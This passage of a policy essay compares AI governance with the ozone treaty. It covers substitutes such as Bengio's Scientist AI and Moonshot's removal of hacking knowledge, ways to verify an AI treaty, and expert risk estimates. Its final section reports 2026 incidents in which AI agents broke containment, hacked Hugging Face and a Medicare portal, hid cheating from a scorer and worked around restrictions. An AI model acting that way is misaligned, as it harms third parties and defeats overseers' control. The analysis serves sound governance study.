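Supervision is also easy to remove, whereas nobody could turn HFC-134a back into a CFC at home. A short program can feed a model's answers back to it as new instructions and carry out whatever it proposes, which turns a general chatbot into an agent. Rules for supervised AI would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how developers build it. Aguirre proposes limits on the computation used to run models, and strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine the three properties. Developers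 of more limited systems would get safe harbors from that liability. That would help create a market for substitutes, much as the ozone limits did.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build a system that predicts without pursuing goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he discussed recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. His proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would be as general and intelligent as its developers could make it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, the pursuit of goals and the means to act, and proposes limiting only the last two.

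Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace the problem to how companies train today's models. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Rewarding it for answers people like may then teach it to steer people. Scientist AI would change both training steps.

Its developers would first rewrite the training data to separate claims from facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that has declared its product safe. The data would record that the company made the statement on a certain date, and the system would have to work out from all the evidence whether the product was safe. The system's core, the Predictor, would learn to estimate how probable any statement is, given all the data. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. If forecasting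 a bank run would cause one, for example, training would not reward the Predictor for making its forecast come true.

A separate program would supply any action the system needed. For example, it might propose installing a software patch and query the Predictor for the probability that the patch would cause a particular harm. A guardrail would block the action if it raised the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set threshold compared with doing nothing. If the probability of harm is 0.1 percent without the patch and 1 percent with it, the log-odds rise by 2.3, from −6.9 to −4.6, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the patch.

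The latest result, from July 2026, is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The argument is that serious harm would require the Predictor to understate danger consistently across many questions, and nothing in training pushes it to do this. Suppose, for simplicity, that a catastrophe requires errors on 20 questions and each error has a one in ten chance. The chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰ if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if they share a cause.

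Much therefore depends on whether errors can share a cause. The proof covers one shared cause, hidden goals, but Bengio and colleagues exclude errors from too little data or computing power. A Predictor that had learned nothing about a new type of weapon could consistently understate the weapon's danger, even without a hidden goal. They also exclude deliberate misuse, and they say their guarantees don't stop anyone from building the Predictor into an agent. A Predictor without hidden goals could still be very useful to someone planning an attack, so Scientist AI, like HFCs, could remove the harm its designers had in mind and leave another.

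Nobody yet knows how well Scientist AI would work as a substitute. The paper sets requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. By late November 2026, LawZero had listed no performance test of a working Scientist AI among its publications. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favorable account of the project, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. HFC-134a was further along in 1987, because chemists could already make a sample and put it in a refrigerator.

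LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero. But its first product will probably be an add-on. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail for existing commercial models, with an entirely new model as a later possibility. A guardrail is closer to better seals on a CFC refrigerator than to a new refrigerant. Frontier companies could keep making the same models, so the guardrail would be easier to sell to them, but it would not be a substitute for those models.

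A guardrail also has to withstand an agent that keeps trying. Suppose it misses one harmful action in a thousand, and an agent proposes a thousand different harmful actions. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. So a guardrail needs to judge each action accurately and also shut down an agent after a few blocked attempts.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

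Developers could also try to keep a model general and autonomous but leave out knowledge that would help people do harm. Moonshot tried this with hacking knowledge before it released the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both from the version it planned to release, but kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared that version with one trained with the security material and tasks included.

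In Moonshot's test, the model received the source code and compiled program of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the previous model and a Chinese rival.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
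|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without it, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Even that may overstate the protection, since attackers can keep trying. If each attempt on every task had the same chance of success, the released model would need five attempts instead of three to beat the other version's score. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the real number is probably higher, but extra attempts are easy to make.

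The effect was small partly because hacking overlaps with programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and test its own fixes has much of what it needs to write an attack. Refrigerants could cool without chlorine, but these skills are a large part of what customers want from a coding model. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so any hacking knowledge in K3 probably remained. The effect might be larger if developers removed the material before the first stage of training, or if they targeted knowledge that fewer customers need, such as methods for making a particular pathogen.

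The released model is still useful. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent. Moonshot can therefore sell the model, but it still has much of the harmful property.

Government tests support this. In July, American and British evaluators had the older K3 attack a simulated corporate network, according to NIST, the US standards agency. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models best at hacking. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June.

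That is consistent with Moonshot's fairly modest stated aim. Maier reports that the company did not want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what was already available, and that it considered K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example to audit old code that nobody has reviewed for security. Both arguments may be right, but they are reasons to accept a dangerous ability, not evidence that the company removed it.

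Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to restore the removed knowledge. Thomson Reuters argues in a technical report that many kinds of institution can bring open-weight models up to frontier performance through further training. An attacker with a good collection of exploits might use similar methods to undo the removal. The removal should last longer in a closed model, because the developer controls any further training. In either kind of model, removing knowledge does little to stop the system from pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

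### What customers pay for

The main commercial objection to substitutes is that generality and autonomy are what customers pay for. Aguirre, who wants to forbid combining them, explains that companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output by replacing human labor. A tool that always needs a human operator can't fully replace that labor. If a person must still do or check a fifth of a job, AI can make the job at most five times faster, however fast it does the rest, while an autonomous system doesn't have this limit.

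Generality also saves money. A company can train one model and sell it to lawyers, programmers and accountants, while separate tools for each profession would need their own data, testing and sales staff. Customers may not know in advance which skills a job will require, and an office that uses AI for fifty small tasks might not want to manage fifty products. CFCs were versatile too, but different users could switch to different substitutes, because a hairspray maker didn't need its propellant to clean circuit boards.

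Defenders of limited systems can answer that most of AI's present value may not depend on the most dangerous combination. A fivefold gain in speed is very large by the standards of any earlier office technology. Microsoft's security model handles most of its work without a general model. Many American companies also make do with Chinese open-weight models, but those models are general too, and some work as agents. Their popularity suggests that many customers could do without the newest abilities, which would help a treaty that stopped further progress. However, it is poor evidence that those customers would accept narrow or closely supervised tools.

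Customers may also pay extra for a system they can trust. Patriquin reports that large insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, and quotes a KPMG researcher who thinks the trust gap is widening. A company that can't insure an autonomous agent might prefer a more limited product that it can insure. That advantage would disappear if developers made autonomous agents reliable enough for ordinary business use, even if rarer, catastrophic risks remained.

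Revenue figures can't settle the dispute, because a subscription to a general agent doesn't reveal which of its abilities the customer needed. A better measure is the full cost of a finished task:

cost per task = price of the AI + cost of human time + expected cost of accidents.

Suppose a worker costs $60 an hour. A general agent costs $5 per task and needs five minutes of checking, for a total of $10. A limited tool costs $1 per task but needs twenty minutes of the worker's time, for a total of $21. The tool would become the cheaper option if liability or insurance added more than $11 per task to the agent's cost and nothing to the tool's. Companies could replace these invented numbers with real ones by giving the same work to both kinds of system and recording price, errors and hours.

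Comparisons like Moonshot's would help measure the harmful property. Developers could train two versions of a model, with and without a restriction, and test both on dangerous tasks and ordinary ones. Maier suggests that other companies could report the same comparison. A restriction that lowered hacking scores from 90 to 10 percent and ordinary coding scores by two points would look like a real substitute. Independent testers should then spend a realistic budget trying to restore the lost ability, because a restriction that a small team can undo in a week gives little protection in an open model. Once there is a working Scientist AI, it could be tested against a leading agent on the same research problems.

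The results would also need regular updating. CFC-12 cooled no better in 1990 than in 1986, so its replacements had to match a fixed level of performance. General agents improve every few months and need less human checking, which lowers their cost per task even if the price stays the same. A limited system that competes well today could be far behind in two years unless a treaty also restricted the general agents it was meant to replace.

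## Physical signals that others can check

Each member of any AI treaty would want to know whether the others were complying. Checking this, known as verification, is easier when violations leave physical traces that other countries can measure.

Physical signals can come from the harm (ozone loss), from the restricted activity (CFCs in the air) or from the capacity to carry it out (a chemical plant). Ozone loss appears late and does not identify who caused it. A plant is visible from the start, but owning one may be legal. CFCs in the air come closest to proving that somebody is breaking the treaty.

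### Reports and air samples

Formally, compliance with the Montreal Protocol is judged on the production, import and export figures that each party reports to the Ozone Secretariat. The reports arrive slowly. The Secretariat had received 2024 data from 185 parties by late 2025, and a document for the November 2026 meeting puts the number that have reported for 2025 at 136 of 198. A bigger weakness is that the reports leave out any factory that a government doesn't know about or is hiding.

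Measurements of the ozone layer can't fill that gap, because the weather affects them too much. According to the WMO, the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes the next year's greater loss to weather, so nobody could tell from those two years whether a country had cheated.

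Air samples are much more useful. CFCs survive for decades and winds spread them around the globe, so a flask of air collected on a remote mountain contains some of every country's emissions. Two networks, NOAA's and AGAGE, measure CFCs at 13 remote sites. Neither network needs permission from the countries whose emissions it measures.

### The hidden CFC-11

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. Countries reported that production had been close to zero since 2006, and the treaty required every country to stop by 2010. Old foams and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have shrunk as less of it remained.

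Scientists can work out emissions much as you could work out how fast a tap is running from the water level in a leaking bath:

emissions = amount destroyed in a year + change in the amount in the air.

Around 2016 the air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11. One part per trillion is roughly 23,000 tonnes, so the total was about 5.3 million tonnes. The gas has an average lifetime of about 57.5 years, so the atmosphere was destroying about 92,000 tonnes a year. Without emissions, the concentration would have fallen by four parts per trillion a year. It was falling by only one, or 23,000 tonnes, so about 69,000 tonnes must have been entering the air each year.

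Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, did this calculation with a fuller model and estimated emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, which was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year more than the average for 2002–2012.

The researchers then looked for explanations other than new production. Changes in the winds of the upper atmosphere could have produced up to half of the apparent rise. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, and in their simulations it grew only if emissions did. In Hawaii, autumn air samples high in CFC-11 had also begun to contain high levels of other industrial gases, and that air had come from eastern Asia. Faster leaks from old foams seemed improbable, because the share of their CFC-11 escaping each year would have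 had to double in 15 years. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

Locating the emissions required measurements closer to the source. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan detect polluted air from the mainland, and scientists can use wind data to trace where it came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. The air measurements could not show what the CFC-11 was used for, but according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, investigators had meanwhile found widespread illegal use by Chinese foam makers.

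China stepped up inspections and enforcement, and emissions fell. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the estimates before, during and after the episode.

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China to 2017) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

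Year-to-year changes in global CFC-11 emissions are known more precisely than the levels, which have wide margins of error. Most of the uncertainty concerns how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, and this shifts every year's figure in the same direction. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, before the pandemic slowed industry. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, confirmed that emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level.

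### Five years to notice

Emissions began to rise around 2013. Researchers warned of the rise in May 2018, traced part of it to eastern China in 2019, and confirmed in February 2021 that emissions had fallen. So it took about five years to detect the violation and six to locate even part of it.

The delay arose because an extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year changes its concentration by only about 0.6 parts per trillion, or a quarter of one percent, and a few years of unusual winds can cause a similar change. The air samples also contained only gas that had escaped, and most of the new CFC-11 was probably still inside foam. Montzka and colleagues estimate that secret production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Inspections in China found only small amounts by comparison.

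If the reductions last, the secret production will add less than 2.5 percent to the chlorine in the atmosphere, an amount the ozone layer could tolerate. In an announcement by CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" and said the treaty appeared to have passed.

It passed partly because there happened to be stations downwind of Shandong. Nobody has identified the regions behind the rest of the emissions, because the networks have gaps. Emissions of HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22, are also partly unexplained. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that atmospheric measurements imply emissions of about 14,200 tonnes in 2023, while known sources and reported abatement imply only 1,600 to 3,700. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged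 countries to share data voluntarily. They also discussed new regional monitoring stations but could not agree on the terms for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Existing stations also need money. The gas lasts for decades, but governments have to keep paying people to measure it. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

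### What is visible in AI

AI has no measurement comparable to an ozone reading. Incidents can be evidence that AI is dangerous, but they wouldn't show whether a country had trained a model larger than a treaty allowed.

Computing capacity is the easiest part to see. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, satellites can photograph a data center under construction, and utilities know where their electricity goes. Larger projects are easier to detect this way. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would use about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time would need about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, roughly the load of a large supermarket. Sixteen chips would use less power than one fast charger for electric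 cars.

Other countries may be able to see a data center without knowing whether its operators are doing anything wrong. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions with an old one or simulate the weather, and in each case an outside observer sees only electricity going in and heat coming out. Ozone regulators faced a milder version of this problem because some HCFC plants could also make CFC-11. But CFC-11 ended up in the air, where a station in another country could detect it, whereas training produces a file that can't be detected this way.

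Inspectors inside the building would have more evidence. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, while chips that serve customers can work in small separate groups. Traffic between the chips might therefore show which job they are doing. Reinforcement learning makes the difference less clear, because much of the work is running the model on tasks. A rule that counts reinforcement learning as training, as MIRI's draft treaty does, would require inspectors to recognize it.

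Publishing a model does not show how its developer trained it either. Scher and colleagues plot the training compute of notable recent models, but they are confident in only some of the estimates because public data is lacking. Outside scientists can calculate the error bars on CFC measurements for themselves, whereas outsiders estimating training compute depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

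### How inspectors might check

The draft by Scher and colleagues is among the more detailed recent plans for verifying an AI treaty. It combines several methods because no single method is enough to verify compliance.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where chips are and who holds them | Fairly practical for new chips, hard for those already sold | Tracing the existing stock |
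| On-site inspection | What known chips are doing | Possible now, but intrusive | Exposure of company and state secrets |
| On-chip reporting | The same, with fewer visits | At an early stage | Development, and fitting it to existing chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether there are hidden sites or banned research | Could start soon | Pressure on researchers, protection for informants |

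A register would begin at the chip factories, which could record each new chip before it left. Older chips would be harder to record. Some supporters of a treaty would leave them out because new chips will soon outnumber them, but Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 10 million H100s and a register accounted for 99 percent of them, the missing 100,000 could together perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, 350 times the threshold for the draft's ban. By contrast, a treaty on CFCs that missed 1 percent of production would have failed to prevent about 1 percent of the harm.

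They think voluntary declarations would not be enough either, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other had left some chips undeclared. Their proposal would also let either side demand a challenge inspection at a site it suspects.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips are doing. The draft would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility and at first give inspectors continuous physical access. Their wages would probably be affordable. The chips in a 100,000-chip facility are worth about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, and 50 inspectors at $300,000 each would add $15 million a year, or about half a percent of the chips' value. Exposing secrets is a bigger problem, because an inspector who can confirm that a company is using only approved training methods may also learn how those methods work. Scher and colleagues list leaks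 of sensitive information among their plan's drawbacks. Opening a data center to a rival's inspectors would be even harder if it also did military work.

On-chip reporting could reduce that exposure. A tamper-resistant mechanism would record or limit what a chip does, so inspectors could check whether a rule had been kept without seeing the rest of the work. It might also allow more legal use of the chips, since under coarser checks the rules have to forbid any use that inspectors can't tell apart from training. But Scher and colleagues say that remote methods are at an early stage and that inspectors would still need to know where the chips were. On-chip reporting would therefore have to be used alongside a register and inspections.

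People may notice what instruments miss. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their treaty would ban, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Staff could also expose a large secret project. If each of 500 employees had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. With 50 employees, it would be about 22 percent. In reality, employees' decisions to report aren't independent, and a state that punishes informants can silence most of them at once. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons program only after it had run for many years.

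Spies and satellites would supply much of the remaining evidence, and the draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance. That could reassure the two governments, but it might do less for other countries, which would have to take on trust any accusation based on secret intelligence. By contrast, the scientists who found the CFC-11 published their methods, and two networks measured the gas with different instruments.

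### Whether this would be enough

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement "would be technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today. They add that progress in AI could weaken it.

For large projects the claim is plausible. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, while a cluster at the limit of 16 H100s, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year and need five years to reach 10²⁴. A government that wanted to catch up with today's frontier in secret would need far more chips and power, as well as a large staff, which would give the other side several chances to notice. Scher and colleagues also think that big secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, so the first inspectors would not have to uncover an established hidden program.

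However, "today" meant roughly late 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year, and infer that the smallest cluster inspectors must monitor has to shrink just as fast for the treaty to give the same protection. A threshold of 16 chips would fall to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. At the sixfold rate in the newer estimate, it would fall to about 3 in one year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and would consider wrong even if it were.

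A single breakthrough could be worse, because it might arrive without warning. A model that becomes dangerous because of how people run it might also arrive without warning. Their draft focuses on preventing training, and they say controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

The treaty bans research to stop this erosion, but research leaves the weakest physical signals. Someone may need only a notebook and a few chips to develop a better training algorithm. Until the method turned up in a monitored training run, inspectors would depend almost entirely on interviews, informants and spies. Chip counting is the strongest part of the verification system, but it keeps its value only if inspectors can also detect banned research.

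Monitoring AI also leaves much less room for error than monitoring ozone-depleting chemicals did. An extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year went unnoticed for five years and did limited damage. A secret training run might last 100 days, and if the fear of superintelligence is justified, one successful run could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A government that mainly feared misuse could accept more mistakes, because preventing some dangerous models would still reduce the number in circulation.

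Governments could test the sufficiency claim through trials. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of their agreement that begins with transparency and confidence-building, and the trials could take place during that stage. The United States and China might each offer one data center where engineers ran a mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs while the other side's inspectors tried to tell them apart. The two governments would learn how many violations the inspectors missed, how often they raised false alarms and what secrets they picked up. They would learn little about detecting hidden sites, which is the harder problem, but two willing governments could run such a trial without a treaty.

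## Scientific agreement on the harm

Governments will open their data centers to a rival's inspectors only if they believe the danger is real. In the popular version of the ozone story, scientists reached a consensus that convinced governments to act. But scientists can agree on any one of several questions without agreeing on the others: whether a harm is possible, how it would come about, how large it would be, and what to do about it. Doctors, for example, may all accept that a drug damages the liver while still arguing about how it does so and at what dose.

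### What scientists agreed on in September 1987

By the time of the Montreal conference, few atmospheric scientists doubted that CFCs could destroy ozone. James Lovelock had detected the chemicals in the air in 1971, and chemists had measured in the laboratory how fast chlorine reacts with ozone.

Scientists agreed much less on how much ozone the world would lose. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984, as chemists corrected the reaction rates in their models. In 1986, a large international assessment led by NASA and the WMO projected a loss of about 9 percent by the second half of the twenty-first century if emissions of the two main CFCs continued at their 1980 rate. Scientists had not yet agreed that ozone was declining worldwide.

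The models also failed to explain the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists thought chlorine reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds caused it, while others suspected winds or solar activity. Susan Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986 to look for the cause. In September 1987 a NASA research aircraft flew into the hole from Chile and measured a sharp drop in ozone where chlorine monoxide rose. Chlorine monoxide is a product of the reaction that destroys ozone, so this was close to proof that chlorine was the cause. But the negotiators in Montreal signed before the results came out.

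The Ozone Trends Panel's 1988 report held man-made chlorine mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone loss, so Grundmann's claim that it reached no consensus on the causes is a little too strong. The panel was less sure about the smaller losses elsewhere, and the treaty officially concerned long-term depletion of the whole ozone layer.

People did agree on the options. Grundmann writes that governments could either wait or regulate the chemicals, and that success would mean returning atmospheric chlorine to its earlier level. They still disputed how far and how fast to cut, and the 50 percent cut was a political bargain. So in 1987 there was strong consensus that CFCs could do harm and on the basic chemistry, but only weak consensus on the size of the harm and the right response.

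### Why the public did not wait

Solomon argues that people cared anyway because the problem was personal, perceptible and practical. In Drollette's *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), she says that a threat to people's grandchildren isn't personal enough, whereas people are frightened of getting skin cancer themselves. The problem was also easy to perceive, because anyone who had been sunburned knew what ultraviolet light could do, and people could later understand the satellite pictures of the ozone hole without training in statistics.

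Consumers had a practical way to help, because many spray cans, including deodorants, had easy replacements. Americans bought 2.9 billion spray cans in 1973, according to figures from Solomon's book quoted by the hosts of *Your Undivided Attention*. A slogan of the time was "get on the stick to save the ozone layer", and manufacturers pointed out that a roll-on lasted longer.

American consumers switched from aerosol sprays to roll-ons in the 1970s, years before anyone knew about the ozone hole. The forecast of a small and distant change in the atmosphere was enough to persuade them because it came with a risk of cancer. Most Europeans faced the same risk and could have bought the same roll-ons, but they kept using sprays. The three Ps may have been necessary for the American reaction, but they can't fully explain it.

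*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed between polls, and Democrats were more concerned than Republicans.

Some of AI's harms are also personal. A July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, links chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Skin cancer, however, was a direct result of the ozone loss that the treaty would prevent. A parent who is angry about a chatbot, or a graduate who can't find a job, has reason to want AI regulated, but domestic law might satisfy them both without any limit on superintelligence.

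Loss of control over AI is harder to picture than ozone depletion, and individuals can do less about it. A person could reduce demand for CFCs by switching from spray to roll-on deodorant, but giving up chatbots has almost no effect on the training of the next model, because investors and business customers will still pay for it.

### What AI researchers agree on

The UN panel has members from the United States, China and Russia, and it describes its July report as a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. The panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also says that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases in which they don't are accumulating. This shows broad agreement that a catastrophe is possible, but it doesn't show agreement that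 one is likely, since a lack of guarantees is compatible with a small risk as well as a large one.

The evidence on how a loss of control would come about is growing but incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes models that can detect whether someone is testing them, and models that cheat on tests and learn to hide their plans to do so. But it finds too little evidence to determine whether and how today's behavior would scale up to a loss of control. It adds that even if regulators agreed on a threshold of dangerous ability, they might not be able to tell when a model had crossed it.

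One proposed route to catastrophe is that AI takes over AI research and improves itself faster than people can follow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about timing and governance, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. Company researchers see more unreleased systems, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies, so the split doesn't show which group is right.

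Estimates of the size of the risk vary widely. The best-known survey dates from late 2023, before AI agents were common. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, in this survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of the researchers answered 5 percent or less, so for the mean to reach 16.2 percent, the other half must have averaged at least (16.2 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 27.4 percent.

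At the Harvard event that gave the paper its title, the audience answered a slightly differently worded version of the question before the discussion, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent. These people had chosen to attend an event about extinction from AI.

Individual researchers at AI companies have since given high figures in public. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about a lower level of harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

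| Who | Harm and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience | Similar question | Mean 50.5% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
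| 272 experts | Catastrophe in 2025–2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |

Many of these numbers can't be compared directly. Someone could accept all 18 of the 272 experts' estimates, which look the most alarming, and still think extinction very unlikely, because a $100 billion disaster is far smaller. The risks also overlap, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is lower than the 85 percent that 18 independent risks of 10 percent each would give (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

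Surveying language models doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Their answer falls between the researchers' median and mean, which is unsurprising because the models are trained on what people have written.

Researchers agree more about what to do next than about the size of the risk. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both sign such a statement, because both would want to be able to slow development. Sandle (2026)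 reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

The statement calls for the ability to slow down, but not yet for a slowdown. The Vienna Convention similarly left the cuts for later. The UN panel can't recommend a slowdown, because its mandate rules out policy recommendations. The mandate also excludes military AI.

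### Whether the 2026 incidents are an ozone hole

The ozone hole turned a slow, abstract problem into an emergency. Solomon thinks the hole played a large role in persuading many countries to join the treaty. Some people hope a series of AI incidents in 2026 will do the same.

The best known incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents, in training or testing in closed environments between May and July, found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's servers. In the final phase, while working on a test of hacking skill, they attacked the platform to hide their cheating from a scoring program that didn't exist. OpenAI had wiped the agents' communication channels between training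 and testing, but training had already reinforced the behavior.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government heard about it only in September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

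Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behavior by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases show that capable agents sometimes exceed their instructions outside the laboratory, and that their developers may not notice for weeks or months. People disagree about what else they show. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, who says researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows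 it. He thinks the Hugging Face incident combined all three in a real system. The panel accepts that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, but is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

Fernández-Macías reads the same events as "obedience, not rebellion". Around 1,200 agents broke containment to complete a task people had given them, and nothing suggests they wanted to escape. On this view the agents can't originate goals, so whoever sets the goals and the conditions is responsible. That is a good argument about blame but less reassuring about safety, because an agent that will break into another company's servers to finish an assigned task can do a great deal of damage without any aims of its own.

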